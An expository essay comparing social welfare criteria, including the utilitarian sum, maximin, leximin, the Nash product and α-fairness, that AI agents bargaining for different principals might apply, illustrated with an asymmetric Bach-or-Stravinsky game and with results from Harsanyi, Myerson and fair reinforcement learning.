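# Which social welfare criterion should AI agents apply in mixed-motive interactions?

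## Mixed-motive games and the rival criteria, on one example

A social welfare criterion is a rule that ranks outcomes for a group based on how good each outcome is for each member. Economists use such rules to compare policies or distributions of income, and the rules now also have a use in interactions between AI agents. An AI agent here is a software system that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, its *principal*. When agents with different principals meet, the principals' interests often agree in some respects and conflict in others. Game theorists call this a *mixed-motive interaction*. For example, a buyer and a seller both want the sale to happen but disagree about the price.

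Many such meetings are likely. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe agents as market participants that can search, negotiate and transact for the people they represent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agents to do this at a scale and speed that humans cannot directly oversee. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of systems built from several language models, divides them into cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive systems and classes most realistic settings as mixed. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that current agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they meet as long-lived peers with their own goals.

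As Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, even agents that are perfectly loyal to their principals will have conflicting goals if the principals want different things.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in real goods that the company ran in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, each employee got a budget of $100, and Claude agents did all the bargaining without human sign-off. In the run whose deals the employees carried out, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The company also ran parallel versions in which a weaker model represented some of the participants. The same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model represented the seller, and for $38 when the weaker one did. Presumably both people preferred either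 sale to no sale, so both deals count as successful cooperation, even though the seller got $27 less in the second. In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees in six offices. By October 2026 the company was asking law firms how lawyers serve a client while keeping the outcome fair, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Financial Times report.

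### Several ways to cooperate

Some definitions help show what the instruction "cooperate" leaves out. A *payoff*, or utility, is a number for how good an outcome is for one party. People dispute whether payoffs can be compared between parties, but the calculations below assume they can. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

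If all the agents receive the same payoff, their designer has little to decide. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that, for learning agents with a common payoff, Pareto-optimality and welfare maximisation are equivalent, and that the remaining difficulty is getting separate agents to settle on the same optimum when there are several.

The prisoner's dilemma is harder. Each of two players can cooperate or defect. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the version in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and has a total payoff of 2, against 6 for mutual cooperation. A designer who asked only that the agents reach equilibrium would therefore be asking for mutual defection. But "cooperate" is at least a clear instruction in this game, because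 there is only one obvious way to do it.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, observe that research on cooperation among learning agents has mostly used games of this sort. Treaties, trades and out-of-court settlements are often different. Many possible treaties would leave every signatory better off than no treaty, but the signatories prefer different ones. Stastny and colleagues define a *bargaining problem* as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the principals' preferences conflict. In such a game, several outcomes count as cooperation, so an instruction to "cooperate" doesn't specify which one to pursue. The *disagreement point*, or fallback, is what the parties get if they fail to agree, and some of the criteria below use it.

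### The asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game

A very small bargaining problem shows how the main criteria differ. Two people want to go to a concert together, and each sends an agent to buy a ticket. The agents choose simultaneously between Bach (B) and Stravinsky (S). In Stastny and colleagues' version, the payoffs are as follows, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses S |
|---|---|---|
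| Agent 1 chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both (4, 1) and (2, 2) are Nash equilibria, because an agent that switches alone ends up at a different concert from its partner and gets 0. Both are also Pareto-optimal. Agent 1's principal prefers Bach and agent 2's principal prefers Stravinsky, so moving from one outcome to the other always makes one of them worse off. The natural disagreement point is (0, 0).

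One more equilibrium shows what the agents could lose if they have no way to agree on a concert. In it, each agent randomises independently, with agent 1 choosing B two thirds of the time and agent 2 choosing B one third of the time. Neither can do better by changing its odds, but they miss each other in five cases out of nine. Their expected payoffs are only 4/3 and 2/3, which is worse for both than either concert. Stastny and colleagues, who also trained learning agents on a repeated version of this game, regard it as a minimal example because neither agent ever profits from a mismatch. The game therefore lacks the temptation to cheat found in a prisoner's dilemma.

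The agents can do better with a coin that both can see. They agree in advance to choose B on heads and S on tails, and neither gains by ignoring the toss, so the agreement is a *correlated equilibrium*. If the coin lands heads with probability $p$, the expected payoffs are $(2+2p,\ 2-p)$. A fair coin gives (3, 1.5), and the agents can reach any point on the line between (2, 2) and (4, 1) by varying $p$.

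### What each criterion picks

Write $u_i$ for the payoff of agent $i$'s principal and $d_i$ for that principal's payoff at the disagreement point.

The *utilitarian sum* maximises $\sum_i u_i$. Bach has a total of 5 and Stravinsky a total of 4, so the criterion selects (4, 1). If the agents use a coin that lands on Bach with probability $p$, the expected total is $4+p$, which is still largest when they always choose Bach. The calculation doesn't use the fallback.

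*Maximin* maximises $\min_i u_i$, the smallest payoff. That is 1 at Bach and 2 at Stravinsky, so maximin selects (2, 2). Again, a coin would do worse by this criterion.

The *equal-gains* (or egalitarian) solution from bargaining theory maximises $\min_i (u_i - d_i)$ among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. It is based on each party's gain over the fallback, whereas maximin is based on each party's final payoff. With a fallback of (0, 0), both rules select (2, 2). They differ if one side has a better fallback. If agent 1's principal would get 1 from an evening alone, the disagreement point is (1, 0). Stravinsky then gives gains of 1 and 2, and Bach gives gains of 3 and 1, so the smallest gain is 1 either way. The equal-gains solution is a lottery that selects Bach with probability 1/3 and Stravinsky otherwise, which gives each side an expected gain of 5/3. Maximin still selects (2, 2), and maximising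 the sum still selects (4, 1).

*Leximin* is maximin with a tie-breaking rule. If two outcomes have the same smallest payoff, it compares the second-smallest payoffs, then the third-smallest, and so on. Maximin produces no tie in the concert game, so leximin also picks (2, 2). Between (1, 2) and (1, 3), maximin is indifferent, while leximin and the sum both choose (1, 3). With three agents, the tie-breaking rule can disagree with the sum. Between (1, 2, 9) and (1, 3, 4), maximin is indifferent because the smallest payoff is 1 in both. Leximin chooses (1, 3, 4) because its second-smallest payoff is 3 rather than 2, while the sum chooses (1, 2, 9) because its total is 12 rather than 8.

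The *Nash product*, also known as the Nash bargaining solution, maximises $\prod_i (u_i - d_i)$, the product of the gains over the fallback. John Nash devised both this rule and the equilibrium concept above, and *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) warns against confusing them. The product rewards both larger gains and a more even spread of them. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) illustrates this with payoffs of (4, 4) and (2, 6), which have the same sum but products of 16 and 12. Still, the Nash product does not guarantee protection for whoever has least. With a fallback of zero for all three agents, it ranks (1, 2, 9) above (1, 3, 4), by 18 to 12, as the sum does.

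In the concert game both outcomes have the same Nash product, because 4 × 1 = 2 × 2. If the parties toss a coin that gives (4, 1) with probability $p$ and (2, 2) otherwise, the product of their expected payoffs is $(2+2p)(2-p) = 4+2p-2p^2$. This peaks at $p=1/2$, so the rule picks a fair coin, which has expected payoffs of (3, 1.5) and a product of 4.5. The standard theory of the Nash solution assumes that the parties can mix outcomes in this way. The calculation uses payoffs *ex ante*, as the parties expect them before the toss. If payoffs are judged *ex post*, as they turn out, the product is 4 whether the coin gives (4, 1) or (2, 2), so tossing it has no advantage.

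| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Smallest payoff | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | (4, 1) | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Fair shared coin (expected) | (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Mismatch | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stastny and colleagues also list the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get. These gains are 4 and 2, and a fair coin gives each party three quarters of its largest gain, so in this game the rule selects the same outcome as the Nash product.

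### One formula for the whole range

The sum, the Nash product and leximin look like separate inventions, but a single formula with one adjustable number connects them. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, include it among the functions that an AI system could maximise. Economists and engineers know it as α-fairness:

$$W_\alpha(u) = \sum_i \frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \ge 0,\ \alpha \ne 1), \qquad W_1(u) = \sum_i \log u_i .$$

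The payoffs must be positive, and the formula recovers the Nash bargaining solution only if they are measured from the fallback. At α = 0 the formula is just the sum. At α = 1 the fraction would divide by zero, so the logarithm replaces it. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so maximising it also maximises the Nash product. As α grows, the smallest payoffs count for more, and Chen and Hooker give maximin as the limiting case. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020), whose parameter runs in the opposite direction, proves a slightly stronger result for its own allocation problem: beyond some finite value of the parameter, whatever maximises the formula is also the leximin choice.

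*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* interprets α as a rate of exchange. If agent $j$ is better off than agent $i$, a small gain for $i$ offsets a loss to $j$ that is $(u_j/u_i)^\alpha$ times as large. At (4, 1), the ratio of payoffs is 4, so a small gain for the worse-off agent offsets an equal loss to the other at α = 0, a loss four times as large at α = 1, and a loss sixteen times as large at α = 2.

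In the concert game, the choice between the two concerts flips exactly at α = 1. To see this, put $x = 2^{1-\alpha}$. Then $4^{1-\alpha} = x^2$, and the difference in welfare between Bach and Stravinsky is

$$W_\alpha(4,1) - W_\alpha(2,2) = \frac{x^2 + 1 - 2x}{1-\alpha} = \frac{(x-1)^2}{1-\alpha}.$$

The numerator is a square and is positive whenever α differs from 1, so the sign depends only on the denominator. (4, 1) has higher welfare for every α below 1, and (2, 2) has higher welfare for every α above 1. At α = 1 both have welfare log 4. The ranking reverses at exactly 1 because of these particular payoffs. For (1, 2, 9) against (1, 3, 4), it reverses just below α = 1.8.

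If the agents have a shared coin, the designer's choice of α determines how often they go to hear Bach in this game, and the recommendation shifts gradually from one concert to the other as α rises. For α up to 1/2, the formula recommends Bach every time. Above that, the best probability of Bach falls steadily, to 1/2 at α = 1, about 0.24 at α = 2 and about 0.05 at α = 10.

### Why the dispute is about asymmetric games

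In the more familiar version of Bach or Stravinsky, the payoffs are (3, 2) if both choose B and (2, 3) if both choose S. This is still a bargaining problem, since the principals prefer different concerts. But the game is *symmetric*, meaning that for every attainable pair of payoffs (a, b), (b, a) is attainable too.

All the criteria defined above are *impartial*, meaning that an outcome's ranking doesn't change if the parties swap places. This makes (3, 2) and (2, 3) equally good, so the agents can toss a fair coin between them, for an expected (2.5, 2.5). The sum is still 5, but the smallest payoff rises from 2 to 2.5 and the Nash product from 6 to 6.25. The same reasoning works for any symmetric game where the agents share a coin. Mixing (a, b) with its mirror image gives each side $(a+b)/2$, which keeps the total the same, cannot lower the smallest payoff, and raises the product by $((a-b)/2)^2$.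 The agents can therefore satisfy every criterion by mixing the outcome with the largest total with its mirror image.

Stastny and colleagues make the stronger claim that *all* impartial welfare functions recommend the fair coin. This needs two small qualifications. The sum ranks the coin equal to (3, 2) and (2, 3), because all three have the same total. Elitist welfare, an impartial rule that counts only the largest payoff, ranks the coin lower than either, though *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* remarks that this rule has little to do with fairness. The coin matters because without it, the equilibrium that treats both sides alike has them randomise separately and is worth only 1.2 to each.

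Impartiality also settles some asymmetric cases. Stastny and colleagues consider a game whose two equilibria have payoffs (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto-optimal, since the second party prefers 11 to 10. Swapping the payoffs in (1, 11) gives (11, 1), which is worse for both parties than (15, 10), so any criterion that is impartial and respects improvements for everyone must choose (15, 10). Clear cases may be common, at least in test suites. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models in two-player games, the criteria largely agree, except in Chicken, where each of two drivers wants the other to swerve.

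The same test does not settle the concert game. Swapping the parties in (4, 1) gives (1, 4), which is better than (2, 2) for one side and worse for the other, and impartiality alone cannot determine whether the gain or the loss matters more. Two principals who both want to be fair can therefore send out agents with different criteria, one heading for Bach and the other for Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*.

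## The case for maximising the sum of payoffs

In the concert game, an agent that maximises the sum goes to Bach. Moving from Stravinsky to Bach raises agent 1's payoff by 2 and lowers agent 2's by 1, and a utilitarian counts both changes at face value, no matter whose they are. Defenders of the sum think impartiality requires nothing more than this. Their best-known arguments instead derive the sum from assumptions about how to choose sensibly under risk.

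### Harsanyi's two arguments

The economist John Harsanyi developed the main ones. Harsanyi, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), proved what economists now call the social aggregation theorem. It relies on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a set of consistency conditions on choices between lotteries. Anyone who meets them chooses as if they had given every outcome a number and then picked the lottery with the highest expected number. As Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem, it has three assumptions:

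- Each member of the group has preferences over lotteries that satisfy the axioms.
- The "social observer", meaning whoever ranks outcomes for the group, also has preferences that satisfy them.
- The observer respects unanimity (the Pareto principle). If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If some members prefer one lottery and nobody prefers the other, the observer prefers it too.

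It follows that the observer ranks every lottery $p$ by a weighted sum of the members' expected payoffs, with positive weights $a_i$ and a constant $b$:

$$W(p) = a_1U_1(p) + \dots + a_nU_n(p) + b.$$

In outline, the proof starts with two lotteries that give every member the same expected payoff. They must have the same social value because everyone is indifferent between them, so social value depends only on the list of expected payoffs. If a mixture takes $p$ with probability $\lambda$ and $q$ otherwise, each member's expected payoff from it is $\lambda U_i(p) + (1-\lambda)U_i(q)$. Since the observer satisfies the axioms too, the mixture's social value is the same weighted average of the social values of $p$ and $q$. Social value is therefore a linear function of the expected payoffs, plus a constant. The last part of the unanimity assumption then allows all the weights in that function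 to be positive.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption about the observer. It implies that the value of a fair coin toss is the average of the values of its two results, so the observer can never rank the toss above both of them. The Nash product violates this in the concert game, where it is higher for a fair coin toss than for either concert. Peitler (2024) concludes in *Rational Bargaining* that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are not rational in the sense economists require of individuals.

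The theorem leaves the weights open. In the concert game, an observer who uses weights of 1 and 1 chooses Bach, by 5 to 4, while one who uses weights of 1 and 3 chooses Stravinsky, by 8 to 7. Both satisfy every assumption of the theorem. Peitler proposes rescaling each party's payoffs so that the fallback is 0 and the party's best outcome is 1, and then adding them. The two concerts then tie at 1.5. Peitler keeps the unscaled sum for payoffs with an absolute meaning, such as the amount each person would pay for an outcome.

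Harsanyi's other argument is meant to justify equal weights. In it, someone must choose for the group without knowing which member they will turn out to be, and gives each possibility the same probability. If this *impartial observer* maximises expected utility, they maximise the average payoff, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i U_i$, which ranks outcomes the same way as the sum when the group's size is fixed. An observer with an even chance of being either concertgoer expects 2.5 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky. The essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that Harsanyi thought he needed no extra ethical postulate for equal weights, because they follow from the equal probabilities.

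This argument requires more assumptions than the aggregation theorem does. The observer has to imagine having another person's preferences as well as their circumstances, and Mongin and Pivato doubt that anyone can do this fully. John Rawls rejected the assumption of equal probabilities. The factor $1/n$ also means little until someone fixes the payoff scales, since doubling all of one member's payoffs has the same effect as doubling that member's weight.

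Amartya Sen raised a more basic doubt about what the numbers measure. If someone prefers an even chance of $1,000 or nothing to a sure $500, their utility function must rise more between $500 and $1,000 than between nothing and $500. But that only restates their attitude to the gamble, and need not mean that the second $500 does them more good than the first. If the numbers don't measure how well off people are, adding them up is not utilitarianism as Bentham or Mill understood it. Mongin and Pivato think the axioms neither establish the utilitarian reading nor rule it out, and that further axioms can support it.

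For agents with different principals, differences in belief may matter more. The aggregation theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato report an impossibility result for people who form their own probabilities: if two people with different utility functions agree on the ranking of at least one pair of prospects, an observer can satisfy the corresponding assumptions only if the two have identical beliefs.

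Suppose a machine has one prize to give to either of two principals. Principal 1 is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow, and principal 2 is 90% sure that it won't. Both would prefer the plan "principal 1 wins if it rains, principal 2 if it doesn't" to a fair coin toss, because each would then expect to win with probability 0.9. A machine that maximises an equally weighted sum, using a single set of probabilities, gives the plan and the coin toss the same score. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that a Pareto-optimal policy must evaluate each principal's payoff using that principal's own beliefs, and must shift priority over time towards the principal whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Here, rain would move the weights from 1:1 to 9:1 in principal 1's favour. So a sum with fixed weights is safe only if the principals share their forecasts,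 or have agreed to defer to the same ones.

### Before and after the coin lands

Suppose two agents can either toss a fair coin to decide between payoffs of (10, 0) and (0, 10) or settle for a certain (4, 4). If they don't agree, each gets zero. Before the toss, each agent's expected payoff from the coin is 5, so both prefer it to (4, 4), even though one of them will end up with nothing.

| | Coin, judged ex ante | Coin, judged ex post | Sure (4, 4) |
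|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Smallest payoff | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Nash product | 25 | 0 | 16 |

Every criterion favours the coin flip when applied ex ante, to expected payoffs. Maximin and the Nash product favour (4, 4) instead when applied ex post, to the payoffs after the flip. The sum favours the coin flip either way, because the expected total equals the total of the expected payoffs, an equality that does not generally hold for products or minimums.

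This gives the sum a practical advantage. If (4, 4) is still available after the toss, two agents that follow the Nash product and reconsider at that point will agree to toss the coin and then want to undo the result. People behaved somewhat similarly in a laboratory experiment reported in *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018), where the most common pattern was to choose the option that was fair ex ante and later switch to the one that was fair ex post. Andreoni and colleagues note that the switch can be read as inconsistency over time, or as loyalty to a rule that never ranked outcomes alone. On the second reading, switching was not a mistake.

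Peter Diamond used a similar case against Harsanyi in 1967. Two people want one indivisible prize equally. The sum is 1 whether A gets the prize, B gets it or they toss a coin for it, so a utilitarian is indifferent among the three. Diamond thought the toss strictly better because it gives both people a chance. If he is right, a fair-minded observer should not satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and Harsanyi's theorem loses its main assumption.

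Peitler replies that the toss is attractive because of things the example is meant to exclude. People may care about the procedure, and losing a public toss may feel better than being passed over. But then the payoffs should include that feeling, and the toss will have the higher sum too. A toss is also the obvious way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. Peitler suggests imagining a coin tossed in secret by an arbitrator known to be unbiased, and asking whether the toss still seems better than simply choosing someone. Many people will probably find it less appealing in that case. In practice, though, principals can rarely verify that an AI mediator is unbiased, so guarding against bias is often a good reason to use a coin.

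### Myerson's timing theorem

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, showed how much depends on indifference to timing. He considered rules $F$ that take a set of attainable payoff allocations and choose one of them. The sets are convex, as they are when the parties can use shared lotteries, and comprehensive, which means that lowering anyone's payoff from an attainable allocation gives another attainable one. Suppose the parties will face set $S$ with probability $\lambda$ and set $T$ otherwise. They can wait and apply the rule to whichever set arises, or apply it now to all the plans that cover both. The linearity condition requires the same expected payoffs either way:

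$$F(\lambda S + (1-\lambda)T) = \lambda F(S) + (1-\lambda)F(T).$$

Myerson proved that any rule that satisfies linearity and always picks Pareto-optimal outcomes must be utilitarian. Like Harsanyi's theorem, this one doesn't fix the weights, because sums with unequal weights also meet both conditions.

The concert game shows the effect. Suppose the agents are equally likely to face the original game or its mirror image, in which agent 2's principal is the enthusiast and the payoffs are (1, 4) and (2, 2). The agents can negotiate once they know which game they face, or agree on a plan beforehand.

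| Criterion | Expected payoffs if they wait | Expected payoffs if they plan ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Nash product | (2.25, 2.25) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Equal gains, leximin | (2, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) |

Agents that maximise the sum always go to the enthusiast's concert. Leximin agents that wait get (2, 2) every time, even though both principals would have signed a contract to follow the enthusiast. This is a strong argument for maximising the sum, at least if the agents can't negotiate in advance and the principals are equally likely to be the enthusiast.

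Myerson's other theorem weakens linearity to a concavity condition, under which planning ahead may help everyone but must never hurt anyone. He adds independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that a rule's choice stay the same when options it did not choose are removed. Together with Pareto optimality, these conditions allow only utilitarian and egalitarian rules.

The Nash solution fails the concavity condition. Suppose two agents have an equal chance of either dividing two units of payoff as they like or receiving a fixed (4, 1). If they wait to learn which case they are in before agreeing, the Nash solution splits the two units equally, and their expected payoffs are (2.5, 1). If they agree beforehand, it gives both units to agent 2, for expected payoffs of (2, 1.5), because this raises the product of their expected payoffs from 2.5 to 3. Agent 1 therefore has a reason to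 delay the talks, and agent 2 to hurry them.

### What the agent has to remember

A similar property makes the sum convenient for engineers. If $r_{i,t}$ is the payoff of party $i$ in round $t$, the total is the same whether we add over rounds or parties first, $\sum_i\sum_t r_{i,t} = \sum_t\sum_i r_{i,t}$. An agent can therefore use the sum of the parties' payoffs in each round as its reward. It still has to plan for future rounds, but it doesn't need a record of who received what in earlier ones.

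Other criteria generally require a record of what each party has received so far. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from reinforcement learning, in which software learns from numerical rewards by trial and error. An agent has one last choice between giving a unit to party 1 and giving it to party 2. The paper uses a welfare function that puts more weight on smaller payoffs, so party 2 should get the unit if the parties have (10, 2) so far, and party 1 should get it if they have (2, 10). Maximin and the Nash product give the same answers. With (10, 2), for instance, the product is 30 if party 2 gets the unit and 22 if party 1 does, while the total is 13 either way.

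An agent needs to remember past payoffs only if the designer judges fairness by realised totals rather than expected payoffs. An agent that tosses a fair coin each week to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10) treats both sides equally in expectation and remembers nothing. Reinforcement-learning researchers disagree about whether realised totals should matter. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, maximise *expected welfare*, which means they apply the welfare function to the payoffs of each run and then average the results. They want to avoid calling a policy fair if it is unfair in every run. In their example, this criterion ranks a guaranteed payoff of slightly under 0.5 each above a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

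Siddique and colleagues take the opposite view. They want to maximise the welfare of expected returns, which means averaging over runs before applying the welfare function, and they argue that the alternative can't guarantee fairness because welfare functions are non-linear. This argument is weak because non-linearity explains why the two objectives differ but doesn't show which is right. Their method also doesn't match their stated objective. The agent keeps a running total for each party and gets a reward equal to the increase in welfare at each step. By their own theorem, these rewards add up, in expectation, to the expected welfare of the final totals, which is Fan and colleagues' objective. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) also averages first, and finds that remembering past rewards and randomising each make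 policies fairer. For an agent that maximises the sum, the two objectives are identical.

Storing a record of past payoffs is easy, but a learning agent also has to work out what to do for each possible state of that record. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, show that the number of states grows without limit if the agent remembers everything. Suppose each party gets between 0 and 1 per round and the agent tracks totals in steps of 0.1. After 1,000 rounds there are about 10,000 possible totals per party, and 100 million combinations for two parties. Kumar and Yeoh suggest discounting old payoffs. If the remembered total shrinks by 10% each round, it can never exceed 10, which leaves about 10,000 combinations for two parties however long the interaction lasts.

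Forgetting changes the criterion itself, sometimes for the better, as well as the resources needed to apply it. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is the only participant for ten rounds and then Bob joins. An agent with a perfect memory and an egalitarian goal gives everything to Bob until he catches up, which seems hard on Alice.

Nash welfare can also be computationally hard to maximise. Fan and colleagues prove that finding a policy with close to the highest expected Nash welfare is intractable in general, even in a deterministic environment, because dividing indivisible goods is a special case of the problem. Maximising the Nash welfare of expected returns, however, is tractable. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives bounds on regret, the welfare an agent loses while it is still learning. For the Nash product, these bounds grow exponentially with the number of parties,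 but the product itself can too, so part of the increase only reflects its scale.

### Why the sum is the default

These conveniences explain much of common practice. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes weighted sums as the usual way to combine conflicting objectives in reinforcement learning, and points out that Nash and max-min goals don't fit that form. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) measures the social desirability of outcomes by the sum of rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines "welfare optimality" as maximising the sum and "fairness optimality" as maximising the product, so a reader could easily take the sum as the neutral standard and the product as optional.

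Research on cooperation has also mostly used games with one obvious way to cooperate, where the choice of criterion hardly matters. It can matter a great deal when the parties' roles differ. In one of Siddique and colleagues' simulations, an agent harvests four crops, and each crop counts as a separate objective. A standard algorithm trained on the total earned about 700 points, nearly all from a single crop. The same algorithm trained on the fairness-weighted objective earned about 483, with at least 52 from every crop. With two other algorithms, fairness-weighted training still left the worst-off crop near zero, so a fairer objective doesn't guarantee a fairer result. Such neglect would matter more if the objectives belonged to principals, because someone would have to answer to the neglected principal.

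### How much fairer rules can cost

Utilitarians can also point to what the alternatives give up. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, define the price of a fairer rule as the share of the largest possible total that it loses. They assume that the set of attainable payoffs is convex and that all $n$ parties have the same maximum payoff. Under those conditions the price is at most

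$$1-\frac{2\sqrt n-1}{n}\ \text{ for the Nash product}, \qquad 1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}\ \text{ for max-min fairness}.$$

| Parties | Nash product: largest loss | Max-min: largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44% | 64% |

A two-party example reaches the max-min bound. Two agents share one hour of computing time, and each has a maximum payoff of 1. Agent 1 needs half an hour to reach it, agent 2 needs the full hour, and partial time gives proportional payoffs. Giving each agent half an hour maximises the total, with payoffs of 1 and 0.5. Max-min fairness gives agent 1 twenty minutes and agent 2 forty, for payoffs of 2/3 each. This reduces the total from 1.5 to 1.33, a loss of 11.1%. The Nash product also chooses the half-hour split, so it loses nothing in this example.

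So when two parties have similar stakes, fairness sacrifices little of the total, and the efficiency argument for the sum is weak. It gets stronger as the number of parties grows, or when their stakes differ. In the concert game, the maximum payoffs are 4 and 2, so the assumption of equal maximums doesn't hold. The equal-gains solution there loses 20% of the total and the Nash product loses 10%, both more than the two-party bounds. The bounds are for worst cases, though, and typical losses may be much smaller. These losses are also measured against the maximum sum. An egalitarian could just as well measure how much of the smallest payoff is lost by maximising the sum, and in the choice between (10, 0) and (4, 4) that loss is 100%.

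### Extreme sacrifice, and what utilitarians reply

The main objection to the sum is that it doesn't limit how much one party may lose, as long as others gain more. Fan and colleagues imagine a logistics company whose delivery agent maximises completed deliveries and neglects customers who are hard to reach. When the engineers give the neglected locations more weight, the agent neglects others instead. Adjusting the weights doesn't solve the problem, because maximising a weighted sum can always leave someone neglected.

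One reply is that extreme sacrifices seldom maximise the sum, because extra resources do less good for those who already have more. If two people divide $100 and the payoff from $x$ dollars is $\sqrt{x}$, an equal split gives a total payoff of about 14.1, while giving everything to one person gives 10. This protects people only if the agent adds up payoffs and not dollars. The protection is also weaker when one party gets more out of each dollar. If that party's payoff is $2\sqrt{x}$, maximising the sum means giving it $80 and the other party $20.

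The appeal to diminishing returns also doesn't help with (10, 0) against (4, 4) when the numbers are already payoffs, because they then include any diminishing returns. Some utilitarians instead question the intuition that (4, 4) is better. The essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which applies the theorem to the goals of a future AI, argues that our sense of how to distribute good things is not a reliable guide to distributing utility, a technical quantity defined by choices between lotteries. This argument has some force, but it makes Sen's objection harder to answer. If utility is so different from how well people's lives go, it is less clear why anyone should want to maximise its total.

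Utilitarians can also appeal to the long run. If two parties meet 100 times and a fair coin decides each time who gets 10 and who gets 0, each expects 500 in total and has less than a 2% chance of ending up below the 400 they would get from (4, 4) every time. Maximising the sum therefore looks much less harsh over a long series of interactions than in any one of them, but only if the roles change. In the original concert game, agent 1's principal is always the enthusiast, so a hundred evenings of Bach give 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The roles are also fixed when the same customer always lives far from the depot.

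Side payments are the most direct remedy. Suppose the two concertgoers can transfer payoff one for one, for instance because both value money equally. Agent 1 can then offer Agent 2 a payment of $t$ to go to Bach, which gives (4 − $t$, 1 + $t$). Any payment between 1 and 2 leaves both agents better off than Stravinsky, and a payment of 1.5 gives (2.5, 2.5). With such transfers, every Pareto-optimal outcome has a total of 5, so Bach is optimal under all the criteria, which differ only in the size of the payment.

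Baumann studies a different sort of transfer, in which a planning agent pays or fines learning agents to steer them towards a high total payoff. In his simulations, agents learned to cooperate where they would otherwise have learned to defect. In some games, but not all, they kept cooperating after the payments stopped.

Transfers solve the problem of sacrifice, but a separate rule must decide which transfers are fair. If money is worth the same to both sides, selling the broken bike in Project Deal produces the same total gain at $38 as at $65, so an agent that maximises the sum has no reason to prefer either price.

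## The case for putting the worst-off agent first: equal gains, maximin and leximin

An egalitarian does have a reason to prefer a particular price for the bike. Suppose the seller would have accepted anything above $30, the buyer would have paid up to $80, and a dollar is worth the same to both. The sale then produces a gain of $50, and a price of $55 gives each side half of it.

This is the equal-gains solution. People often group it with leximin and John Rawls's difference principle under the name "maximin" or "Rawlsian", but they can give different results. Suppose principal 1 has 0 without a deal, principal 2 has 90, and a deal gives them 10 more units to divide. The equal-gains solution gives each principal 5 units, for final payoffs of (5, 95). Leximin gives all 10 units to principal 1, for (10, 90). The difference principle does not directly apply, because Rawls did not design it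 for single deals.

### What Rawls's principle covers

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He thought they would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. After that, they would accept inequalities in wealth and position only if these improved the least advantaged group's situation and, ideally, made it as good as possible (*Two Interpretations of the Difference Principle*).

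The principle applies to the basic structure of a society, such as its property law and tax system. It compares groups by their shares of *primary goods*, things like income and opportunity that people want whatever their other aims, rather than by payoffs. A society could satisfy it through taxes and benefits while letting everyone's agents bargain as hard as they like. So a designer who trains agents to maximise the smallest payoff in each game is not applying Rawls's theory, even though machine-learning papers often call this objective Rawlsian.

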